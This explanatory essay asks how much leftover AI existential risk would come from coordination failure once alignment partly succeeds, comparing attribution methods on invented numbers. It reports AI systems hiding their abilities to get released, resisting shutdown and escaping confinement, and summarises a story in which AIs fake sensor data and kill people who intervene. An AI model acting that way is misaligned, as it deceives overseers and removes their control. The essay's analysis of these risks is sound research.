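# If AI alignment were partly solved, how much of the remaining existential risk would come from coordination failure?

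## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's future. Researchers who study it mostly worry about two ways this could happen. AI systems might pursue aims their makers never intended, with nobody able to correct them in time. Or the systems might do exactly what their owners order, while the owners, chiefly companies and governments, compete, fight or cut corners until the result is disastrous for everyone. AI alignment is the effort to give AI systems the aims their makers intend, and it is largely a branch of computer science. Coordinating rivals is a much older problem that involves politics, law and economics as much as engineering.

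The question asks how much of the existential risk that remained after alignment research partly succeeded would come from coordination failure. The answer matters to anyone deciding where to spend money or a career. It is also unusually sensitive to wording, because writers use "existential", "alignment" and "solved" in several senses, and choosing a different sense can change the answer considerably even when the evidence is the same.

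### Which outcomes count

An existential risk is one that could prematurely wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. This is the most widely quoted definition, and it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). An existential catastrophe is the event itself, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been. Besides extinction, Bostrom includes cases where a civilisation never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good order and then ruins its prospects.

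Existential risk covers more than extinction because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, analysts worry at least as much about other outcomes that seem similarly bad, such as a totalitarian regime using advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves also notes that someone living just after such a takeover could not know that it would last, and so could not be certain that a catastrophe had happened. One can still judge how likely the takeover is to last, which is enough to judge the risk.

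Some of the most relevant work uses a narrower definition of existential risk, which changes what an estimate measures. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) considers only extinction, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. This excludes a permanent dictatorship with obedient machines, which better alignment would not prevent. It also excludes a takeover by misaligned machines that kept people alive but powerless, so it is unclear whether the narrower definition raises or lowers the share of risk attributed to coordination failure.

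### Two kinds of failure

Technical misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, because they could not make it do otherwise. Critch and Krueger quote an example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and it keeps making bottles until the unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner. The failure comes from an instruction that left out most of what the owner wanted, and it involves no competition.

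Critch and Krueger give the example of an AI system that can plan and reason about people, and that learns to hide the extent of its abilities so that its developers will think it is harmless and release it. In a 2025 essay that opens the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers that confine it. If this happens on a large enough scale, and people fail to correct it, rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet. Many writers call this an AI takeover, though Carlsmith thinks the word suggests too strongly that the systems planned it together. Many systems with different aims could escape human control separately, continue to fight and trade with each other, and still leave humans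 with no power.

An AI system has intent alignment when it tries to carry out the wishes of its principal, meaning the person, company or state it acts for. The system may try and fail, which is why Critch, in a 2020 post that followed his report with Krueger, separates intent alignment from impact alignment. The principal's wishes also need not be good for anyone else. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to invade a neighbouring country has not gone rogue on Carlsmith's definition, though it would if it refused to hand the army back.

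Coordination failure occurs when several parties end up with an outcome that they would all have accepted a binding agreement to avoid. For example, when fishing crews share a bay, each crew gains from one more haul whatever the others do. They overfish until the stock collapses, though every crew would have accepted a quota that also bound the others.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how coordination could fail among AI companies. Testing a system, choosing its data carefully and studying its side effects all take time and money. If the first company to release a new kind of system wins a lasting advantage, a careful company may lose the market to a careless one. Part of the harm from an accident also falls on people who aren't customers of either company. All the companies might therefore skimp on testing, even if each would prefer that they all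 tested properly. The argument depends on a real advantage to being first, which may not exist, because companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to become clear. The paper examines the pessimistic case and makes no forecast.

The definition specifies a binding agreement, meaning an enforceable one, because countries may sign a safety agreement and secretly continue the work it restricts through classified programmes or private companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, makes this point. It also separates races, in which competition directly reduces safety, from collective action problems, in which measures that everyone favours are not taken. Both count as coordination failure if an enforceable agreement would have left every party better off.

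*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "miscoordination" for failures to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and "conflict" for failures among agents whose goals differ. Miscoordination is always a coordination failure, but conflict is one only when some deal would have suited both sides better than fighting, which game theorists call a bargaining failure. If a small group uses obedient AI to seize power over everyone else, the AI has done what the group intended, so the seizure is not technical misalignment. Nor is it a coordination failure in the strict sense, because the group got what it wanted and would never have agreed to refrain. Technical misalignment and coordination failure therefore need not account for all of the remaining risk.

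### What "partly solved" can mean

By Carlsmith's fairly modest standard, alignment is solved if somebody builds superintelligent AI agents (agents vastly better than human experts at almost any mental task) and becomes able to safely use their main abilities, without having lost control along the way. Comparing this standard with stricter ones helps show what a partial solution might lack.

Alignment methods may work but require extra time or money, or reduce performance. This burden is called the alignment tax. Carlsmith uses "fully competitive safety" to mean a tax so low that a careful developer can keep pace with extremely reckless ones. A tax low enough for the competition that actually exists would be sufficient. If the tax is higher than that, developers under pressure may skip methods they already have and release misaligned systems.

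Some developers may have alignment methods that work while others do not. An actor that solves the problem might still have too little power, relative to less cautious actors, to make a difference. AI systems built by a developer without these methods could then still take over, even if everyone else's systems behave well. Carlsmith sees some room to improve this situation, since almost every actor has reason to fear losing control, and careful developers can share their techniques.

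Alignment methods might work only up to a certain level of capability. Aligned systems at that level could help with the research needed to align more capable ones, but they might also report that they can find no safe way to go further. The remaining risk is misalignment above that level, which developers could exceed because they misjudged where it was or because they could not all agree to stop.

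"Partly solved" could also mean that every system obeys its principal and nobody else. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 online essay, describes a scenario in which obedient systems spread to more and more owners, any of whom can order a system to hide, improve itself and strike first. The essay compares this to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if they all held back. It also notes, as a reason for doubt, that the world has so far survived a comparable standoff over nuclear weapons, though with only nine participants. On this reading, technical misalignment is almost entirely solved, and the remaining risks are war and failed bargaining between principals, a seizure of power by one of them, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as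 AI replaces them.

Two people who agree on every fact can still give different answers if they interpret "partly solved" differently. If it means that every system obeys its principal, then misalignment contributes almost nothing by definition, and the only open question is how to divide the remaining risk between coordination failure and deliberate seizure. If it means that alignment methods stop working above some level of capability, misalignment could still account for most of the risk. A real partial success would probably mix all four conditions, which is one reason to be wary of any estimate given without its assumptions.

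### One human and one AI system, or many of each

Much of the idea that alignment might succeed and still leave a large risk comes from Critch and Krueger's report. They treat the relation between people and AI as delegation and classify cases by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems, naming the humans first. In single/single delegation, one human stakeholder hands a task to one AI system. Multi/multi delegation involves many stakeholders and many systems, and the mixed cases are single/multi and multi/single. A company or a ministry can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough to act like one person.

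Most technical work on catastrophic risk up to 2020 dealt with the single/single case, which was simpler to think about and already hard enough. This focus also seemed justified because, if AI ever caused human extinction, the system could always be said to have failed to do what humans wanted. But that description makes every AI catastrophe an alignment failure, so it makes no sense to ask what risk remains after alignment. The question does make sense if we count the parties involved. We can then suppose that each system serves its own stakeholder faithfully and ask what many such pairs would do to one another.

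Critch and Krueger argue that the single/single case would not last long, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system. Its creators could disagree about how to use it, even if they had agreed while it was hypothetical. They could also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that saw what it could do would try to build their own.

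They set out two views on whether a world of many principals and many systems would cope, and decline to choose between them. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm, or to the engineers who agree on internet standards without a formal hierarchy. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' automated trading systems interacted to produce one of the most dramatic episodes in the history of financial markets, or to the First World War, when military technology had advanced beyond the generals' understanding of it. These hand-picked precedents show that coordination has both succeeded and failed with earlier technologies, but they provide little evidence about the odds with AI.

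Critch's later post goes further and calls progress on single/single alignment inadequate for existential safety. It scores research fields by how much they help, on a scale that Critch calls entirely subjective. Preference learning, the study of how to work out what a person wants, gets 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, the study of how to combine the wishes of many people, gets 7. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, gets 8 even though the same table lists it as a single/single field, so the scores do not simply rise with the number of people involved.

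The 2020 report uses "misaligned" in a broad sense that can mislead readers. It applies the word to any unstoppable AI technology whose deployment humanity could not survive, whatever the reason. An economy of automated companies that used up what people need to live would count as misaligned, even if each company ran just as its founders intended. Someone else would classify the same disaster as a coordination failure.

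### A case that fits both headings

Imagine a company whose tests show signs that its newest AI system is pursuing aims nobody gave it. The engineers ask for six more months. A rival is a few weeks from releasing a similar system, so the managers release theirs at once. The fault is far worse than the tests suggested, and a catastrophe follows.

This was technical misalignment, because the system pursued something no one intended and its developers did not know how to fix it. It was also a coordination failure, because each company would have agreed to wait if the other had to wait too. Either better alignment methods or an enforceable agreement to wait would have prevented the catastrophe.

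Critch and Krueger's own scheme shows that the share of risk attributed to coordination failure depends heavily on how catastrophes are classified. The scheme classifies each catastrophe by the first "yes" to a series of questions: was no single team responsible for the technology, did the team fail to see that it would be unstoppable, did the team fail to see that it was misaligned, and did it get out without the team's permission? If every answer is "no", the release was voluntary. Suppose the company knew how powerful its system was and underestimated only the fault. The case would then be classified as unrecognised misalignment. The race with the rival appears separately, among social conditions that make all such events more likely. Counting the labels would therefore give the race none of the blame, although tracing each event back to its origin might give it nearly all. Dividing the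 risk fairly between two necessary causes requires an explicit rule.

On the main question, some people hold that once AI systems obey their principals, competition between those principals becomes the larger danger. Others hold that misalignment remains the larger danger even after a partial success. Others think the two cannot be separated, because racing would be the reason developers release misaligned systems. Still others place most of the remaining risk elsewhere, such as in a small group deliberately using obedient AI to take power.

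## How to divide a risk between two causes

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published in 2021 by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is a piece of fiction in which technical misalignment and coordination failure both occur. AI systems come to run factories, investment funds and armies, and their work soon becomes too complicated for people to judge except by its results. At first the systems sometimes cheat, as when an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. Developers respond with more audits, cameras and heavier penalties, which train the systems to ensure that nothing ever looks wrong. Eventually machines build and maintain the sensors as well. The systems then seize the sensors, replace the data with readings that always show things going well, and kill or stop the people who try to intervene.

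Many people in the story see the danger in time. For a while they could still shut down the automated economy and find out what it is doing, but a country that did so alone would lose its military standing. Its own AI systems can forecast well what would happen if it stopped and its rival did not. Christiano did not mean the story as a forecast. It assumes that alignment is harder and society handles AI more competently than he expected, and that things still turn out worse.

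Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, compared it in the comments with a similar story by Critch in which coordination was more to blame. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that both failures made such stories much more plausible, and that if either were absent or much less severe, the story would no longer seem very plausible.

So they agreed on what would have prevented the catastrophe, but that doesn't determine what share of it to assign to each failure. There are at least four common ways to divide it.

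### An invented example

Suppose that misalignment has a 50% chance of occurring, coordination failure has a 60% chance, and the two are independent. Suppose also that the risk of existential catastrophe is 40% if both occur, 10% if only misalignment occurs, 15% if only coordination failure occurs, and 2% if neither does. The 2% comes from other causes, such as a small group seizing power. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

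| What occurs | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Percentage points added to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 30% | 40% | 12.0 |
| Misalignment only | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Coordination failure only | 30% | 15% | 4.5 |
| Neither | 20% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Total | 100% | | 18.9 |

### Giving each catastrophe one label

The simplest rule gives every possible catastrophe a single label and adds up the probabilities:

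share of a cause = chance of a catastrophe with that label ÷ chance of any catastrophe

Suppose an analyst attributes every catastrophe that involves misalignment to misalignment. Misalignment then accounts for 14.0 of the 18.9 points of risk, or 74%. Coordination failure accounts for 24%, and the other 2% has neither cause. A second analyst, who checks for coordination failure first, attributes 87% of the risk to it and 11% to misalignment.

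The two analysts agree on every probability in the table and differ only over how to assign the 12 points from cases where both failures occurred, which make up most of the total. Critch and Krueger's classification, with its fixed order of questions, is a rule of this type. Labels are useful for sorting scenarios, but when most catastrophes have two causes, the resulting shares mainly reflect the order of the questions.

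### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes. Their usual measure is the attributable fraction, the proportion by which a risk would fall if one cause were absent. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, writes it as the risk in the whole population minus the risk among unexposed people, divided by the risk in the whole population. If R stands for the total risk of catastrophe, the equivalent for AI is:

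attributable fraction of a cause = (R − R without that cause) ÷ R

Without misalignment, the example has a 60% chance of a 15% risk and a 40% chance of a 2% risk, for a total risk of 9.8%. This is 9.1 points below the original 18.9%, so misalignment's attributable fraction is 48%. Without coordination failure, the total would be 6.0%, a fall of 12.9 points, so coordination failure's attributable fraction is 68%.

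These fractions correctly add up to 116%. *The causal pie model*, an introduction to the idea for biologists, explains why with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source to shine. Removing any one of them puts the light out, so each is 100% responsible and the five add up to 500%. Totals for real diseases can also exceed 100%. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, quote figures from a global study of deaths from oesophageal cancer that attribute 39.1% to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 18.6% to high body mass, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, before counting any other cause.

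The excess arises because each cause's fraction includes the cases that need both causes. Lee and Wu count these cases separately. Among men in Taiwan, they attribute 19.7% of deaths from oral cancer to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the combination and 34.7% to neither. A programme that ended betel chewing would also prevent the deaths from the combination, so it would cut deaths from the disease by 45.6% rather than 18.5%.

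The same method works on the AI example. A baseline risk of 2.0 points would exist with or without either failure. Misalignment alone adds 4.0 points, coordination failure alone adds 7.8, and their combination adds the remaining 5.1. If the two dangers only added up, the risk with both present would be 23%. The example puts it at 40%, and the extra 17 points apply in the 30% of cases where both occur. Lee and Wu leave open how the causes should share the combined part.

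Some researchers think that dividing it is pointless. Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that when several factors jointly determine an outcome, dividing the causation between them numerically is meaningless. This seems right about the 5.1 points, since no further evidence about AI could show which cause they belong to. But not every figure is arbitrary. If we specify how companies would come to stop racing, there is an answer to how far the risk would fall, even if nobody knows it.

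Levine stresses that an attributable fraction assumes one cause disappears and nothing else changes. Real interventions seldom work like that. Persuading people to eat differently would affect mortality differently from liposuction, although both reduce obesity. Likewise, coordination failure could end because many governments signed a treaty or because one government forced all the others to comply. A treaty might not make it any easier for a small group to seize power, but one government's dominance could make it much easier, and the 2% in the example would then be too low.

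Levine also warns that defining a cause broadly inflates its attributable fraction. If we counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, its fraction would be about 100%, and we would learn nothing about the disease. Similarly, if coordination failure included the absence of a worldwide agreement to stop building advanced AI, almost any AI catastrophe could be attributed to it. The strict definition, which requires that all the parties would have accepted a binding agreement, gives a smaller and more informative number.

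### The Shapley share

People who want shares that add up can average over the order in which the causes disappear. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, describe the idea for diseases. Remove the causes one after another, note how much the risk falls each time, repeat this for every possible order, and take each cause's average. They call the result an average attributable fraction. It is an application of the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the gains of a team among its members. For two causes, the formula for coordination failure is:

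contribution = ½ × [(R − R without coordination failure) + (R without misalignment − R without either)]

Removing coordination failure first lowers the risk from 18.9% to 6.0%, or by 12.9 points. Removing it after misalignment lowers the risk from 9.8% to 2.0%, or by 7.8 points. The average of these two reductions, about 10.4 points, is coordination failure's Shapley value. The same calculation gives about 6.6 points for misalignment, and the two values add up to the 16.9 points eliminated by removing both causes. Coordination failure therefore accounts for 61% of the removable risk, or 55% of the whole 18.9%, which includes the 2 points that remain after both causes are removed.

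With two causes, the Shapley rule splits the 5.1 combined points equally. This is a reasonable convention when we have no reason to favour either cause, but the result depends on how finely we divide the causes. If a catastrophe requires misalignment, a race between companies and a race between governments, the rule assigns a third of the risk to each, so the two races together get two thirds. If we group the races as "coordination failure", that single cause gets only half.

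The calculation becomes harder when one cause influences another. Ferguson and colleagues use the example of diet and blood pressure, both of which affect the risk of stroke. A better diet prevents some strokes directly. It also lowers blood pressure, so treating blood pressure afterwards prevents fewer strokes. Their method therefore requires a map of which factors influence which. They applied it to an international study of stroke with ten risk factors. These can be removed in more than three million orders, so they sampled orders at random.

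Racing may affect misalignment in a similar way. Suppose an agreement to end coordination failure also gave developers more time for safety work, and lowered the chance of misalignment from 50% to 30%. The total risk would then fall to 4.4% instead of 6.0%. Coordination failure's attributable fraction would rise from 68% to 77%, and its Shapley share from 61% to 66%. If the two failures are connected like this, an analyst who treats them as independent will attribute too little of the risk to coordination failure.

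### What happens when alignment partly succeeds

If alignment research cuts the chance of misalignment from 50% to 20% and every other number stays the same, total risk falls from 18.9% to 13.4%. "Partial alignment" here means that more systems turn out well, and those that don't are as dangerous as before.

| | Misalignment at 50% | Misalignment at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 18.9% | 13.4% |
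| Share labelled misalignment, if that label takes priority | 74% | 42% |
| Attributable fraction of misalignment | 48% | 27% |
| Attributable fraction of coordination failure | 68% | 73% |
| Shapley share of coordination failure | 61% | 77% |
| Shapley contribution of coordination failure | 10.4 points | 8.8 points |

Coordination failure's share has grown on each of these measures, but its contribution in points has fallen because fewer cases now combine it with misalignment, and those were the most dangerous cases. Its share rose only because misalignment's contribution fell much faster, from 6.6 points to 2.6. It would be true to say that, after alignment research, coordination failure accounts for more than three quarters of the removable risk, but a listener might wrongly conclude that competition between companies or states had become more dangerous.

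This fall in coordination failure's contribution depends on the assumption that the two failures make each other worse. If the risk with both present were 23% instead of 40%, the dangers would add up, and progress on alignment would not change coordination failure's contribution. If the risk were below 23%, progress on alignment would increase that contribution. This could happen if either failure alone was nearly enough for a catastrophe, because avoiding misalignment would still leave most of the danger from conflict. Whether the two failures compound or substitute for each other is a factual question about AI, and it matters more than the choice of formula.

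### When every safeguard has to fail

A quite different model comes from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. These philosophers count the ways humanity might survive and find four. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, which they call alignment, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried. Each of these is a layer of protection, and doom requires all four to fail:

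chance of doom = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Each f is the chance that a layer fails, given that the earlier ones have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing four weighted coins, where a single head saves humanity. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of doom is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. Someone who considers alignment the most reliable layer, and gives the four layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chances of holding, arrives at 21.6%. Because the chances of failure are multiplied together, modest disagreements about each layer produce enormous disagreements about the total.

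In this model, doom happens only if every layer fails, so each layer's failure has an attributable fraction of 100%. Each failure's Shapley share is 25%, however reliable the layer is. Better alignment reduces the total risk but does not change these shares.

The layered model also leaves no risk once alignment fully holds, because Cappelen and colleagues use "alignment" broadly. They expect alignment to fail partly because companies will build AI workers to promote their own success, often at the expense of rivals, which puts the AI in conflict with some humans. But an AI worker that faithfully serves its company has intent alignment, and much of the harm from such rivalry would count as coordination failure. The ban is also an imperfect measure of coordination. It might fail because companies and states are racing, but it might equally fail because governments don't believe that AI is dangerous,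 in which case there is no agreement they would all have wanted.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects in a published reply that one working layer may not be enough. The model suits a sudden disaster with a clear source. Other risks accumulate as AI spreads through many connected institutions and makes them more fragile, until a shock makes them fail together. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes and which builds up while each bank still seems sound. Even if scientific barriers stopped AI from becoming more powerful, the systems already in use could be enough to produce this danger.

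The objection seems strong for gradual disempowerment and weaker for a sudden takeover, which a ban or reliable oversight could prevent. This suggests using different models for different dangers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reaches a similar view after examining misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive pressure. It argues that these can interact, but that this does not justify merging them into one universal risk equation. Blocking an essential step on one path reduces the risk from that path, but analysts still have to check for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before drawing conclusions about the total risk. The invented example is open to the same criticism, since it assigns a single number to "both failures" and hides the differences between a war and a slow loss of influence.

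### Risk removed per unit of effort

Someone deciding where to spend money or a career needs a fourth measure:

return on effort = (risk before − risk after) ÷ effort spent

In the original example, lowering the chance of coordination failure by one percentage point removes about 0.22 points of total risk, and lowering the chance of misalignment by one point removes 0.18. Coordination is the better target if both improvements are equally difficult. After the chance of misalignment has dropped to 20%, a one-point improvement in coordination removes only 0.16 points, because each failure is less harmful without the other. A one-point improvement in alignment still removes 0.18, so alignment is now the better target under the same condition, even though coordination failure's Shapley share has risen from 61% to 77%.

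If the two failures were substitutes, the lesson would be the opposite. Suppose the risk is 40% whether one failure occurs or both. Cutting the chance of misalignment from 50% to 20% then means that a one-point cut in the chance of coordination failure reduces the risk by 0.30 points instead of 0.19. People have this situation in mind when they say that solving alignment is of little use if the world cannot coordinate.

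The two risks will seldom cost the same to reduce, either. If a budget could lower the chance of misalignment by ten points or the chance of coordination failure by two, it would be better spent on alignment in the original example, even though misalignment has the smaller share of the risk. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that the best strategy across their four layers depends partly on how much people can change each layer's chance of holding. Levine makes the same point about public health, where a risk factor with a higher attributable fraction does not deserve priority until someone has asked what interventions exist, what harm they might do, and whether they would alter other risks.

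Shah and Critch agreed that both failures were essential to the story. Shah guessed that, all else being equal, technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on intent alignment, but thought it mattered more which topic a given person found interesting. Critch agreed about personal interest but wanted more people to work on coordination, because nearly everyone concerned with existential risk was already working on alignment. Critch's argument depends on how few people were working on coordination, so it could hold even if coordination failure accounted for the smaller share of the risk.

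## The case that competition becomes the larger danger

Suppose alignment research succeeds well enough that every AI system does what its principal wants. Some researchers think people could still lose control of the future, because competition among principals would lead each to hand over more decisions to machines than it would like. Critch has developed this argument in stories about ordinary companies.

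### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines software that helps run companies. It reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. Highly automated firms close deals faster than others and increasingly trade with each other. Eventually the mining, construction, utility and robotics companies form a network, which Critch calls the production web, that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Within a few years, most companies in the network have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

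People do well at first. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to convince a court that the companies are doing harm. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would have audited. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies have fortified their factories and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until nobody can survive.

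Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but the production web moves to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations take little more than a year to win the public over with free houses and start covering the Earth with factories.

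Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for one that tends to continue when somebody interferes with a participant, and that doesn't depend on who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone who wanders off will catch up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

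In the production web, competition continues even if one company is corrected or closed, because another can take its place and the market rewards whichever company automates next. Critch still wants AI systems to have strong preferences against harming humanity, but also wants to reduce the competitive pressure and change how companies deal with each other. Some processes that continue regardless of what happens to individual participants could be useful. For example, Critch supports a proposal for market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI, which might keep pace with the technology better than a single regulator.

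The variations show that the argument doesn't depend on any one detail. But they are weak evidence about real economies, because Critch chose how each one ends.

### Would an obedient company do this?

Christiano replied to Critch online by asking at what point a company with aligned systems would act against its shareholders. He argued that such a company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but the proceeds would still belong to people, who could spend them as they liked. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned AI chief executive would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories, and would have good reason to warn the board. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that the systems in Critch's stories were not aligned with their owners, so the stories described the familiar technical problem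 of alignment.

Critch's wording gives this objection some support. He describes the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" that earlier training tuned for productive business practices. Such objectives might differ from what the shareholders want.

Critch answered by describing the decisions more closely. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. Rivals that hold fewer meetings move faster, so the board tells the AI to act without checking. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that they all stop doing this, but they never reach a deal. Critch called this a bargaining failure, and added that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls can compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied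 by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation applies only if nobody repairs the shortfalls along the way.

Christiano was not persuaded. To him, a central example of misalignment was a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while knowingly leading them towards something they would hate. Better alignment methods would let a company act quickly without drifting from what its owners want, so the story seemed to him a reason to work on alignment.

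Another participant gave an answer in which the AI need not be faulty. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the area where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. An AI that faithfully maximised the share price could therefore leave the shareholders worse off. This shows that serving a company is different from serving its owners, though shareholders who noticed the harm could vote to give the AI a better target.

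Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, thought that governments would intervene. The leading states already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they and everyone else were going to die. These states are few enough to negotiate and rich enough to slow down somewhat. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its principal would remove most of the danger.

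Critch responded with a more gradual scenario, in which two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a faction within one of them cares only about efficiency. The faction grows too subtly to alarm anyone and gives its culture an advantage, so the other culture copies it. Christiano asked why this faction would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. Critch said that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to invest in the efficient faction's companies or copy them. But this assumes that the faction is already ahead, and he and Christiano never agreed on how it got there.

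They also disagreed about whether a terrible outcome shows that some part of the system was misaligned. Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026) that it does not. We should decide what counts as aligned before we see the result, much as negligence law judges an action by what someone could have known at the time.

Großmann also argues that aligning each part of a system does not align the whole. In one example, software sends police wherever they have recorded the most crime. More police in an area record more crime there, so the software sends even more. This can run out of control even if the records are accurate wherever the police go. AI can also make it so easy to submit applications or public comments that people overwhelm an office that relied on the effort involved to limit numbers, even though each submission may be reasonable. Developers could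 try to align whole groups of AI systems, but Großmann expects the same difficulty to return when those groups interact with human institutions.

This shows that a system of aligned parts can be harmful, but not how often it would be, or that the harm would be existential. Großmann cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved badly, but acknowledges that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

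### How a small disadvantage adds up

An invented example helps to show what Critch and Christiano disagreed about. Suppose one sector of the economy reinvests everything it earns and grows by 20% a year. The rest of the economy serves people and grows by 15%. The reinvesting sector starts with 10% of the economy, so after t years:

its share = (0.1 × 1.20ᵗ) ÷ (0.1 × 1.20ᵗ + 0.9 × 1.15ᵗ)

| Years | Share held by the reinvesting sector | Size of the sector that serves people, relative to the start |
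|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 25 | 24% | 33 |
| 50 | 48% | about 1,080 |
| 100 | 89% | about 1.2 million |

The reinvesting sector comes to dominate the economy without attacking anyone or breaking any law. But after 50 years the sector that serves people is also more than a thousand times larger, so human consumption can rise enormously even as that sector's share of the economy falls.

Christiano expected the disadvantage to be much smaller than in this example. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, simple compounding gives a loss of only about a third.

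The disadvantage might also shrink over time. Suppose both sectors earn a 20% return, and the one that serves people grows more slowly only because it spends a quarter of its earnings on them. In the table, this spending rises by 15% a year, in step with the sector's wealth. If the spending rose by 10% a year instead, it would still reach 117 times its starting level after 50 years, and the reinvesting sector would never hold more than about 18% of the economy.

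For the reinvesting sector to take over, serving people must be a burden that keeps growing in proportion to the economy. Food and housing probably won't be, and Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. Human oversight might be, because a company that has to wait for people to approve its decisions may grow more slowly than its rivals however rich it becomes. Critch's story about the boards is therefore more worrying than the cost of keeping people alive, unless alignment becomes good enough to make the board meetings unnecessary.

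A falling share could also matter when people and machines both need something in fixed supply, such as land. Landowners can keep their land as long as the law protects them, but people who have to buy or rent must bid against a much richer sector.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why the law might stop protecting people. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the main reason is that these institutions can't function without people. They think we overlook this dependence because we have never seen it end.

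In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy things mainly because employers need their work. If AI can do almost all of that work more cheaply, most income will no longer go to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what workers want. The change could begin before AI can do the work, because people who expect it to replace them have less reason to train for jobs.

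Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to act against the population they come from, which limits what a ruler can do. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to police the streets would depend on its citizens even less. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

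Harmful ideas and customs have so far needed human followers to survive. Communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail, and the ideas often disappeared with them. If AI systems produce and pass on most of a culture, an ideology could spread even as it ruined its human followers.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. People can afford to live, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Citizens could ask the state to regulate AI-made culture, but that would give it more control over what they see and think. They could demand more direct democracy, but that would give AI-made culture more influence over the state through its effect on voters' opinions. Meanwhile, companies could use their growing wealth to lobby against any limits.

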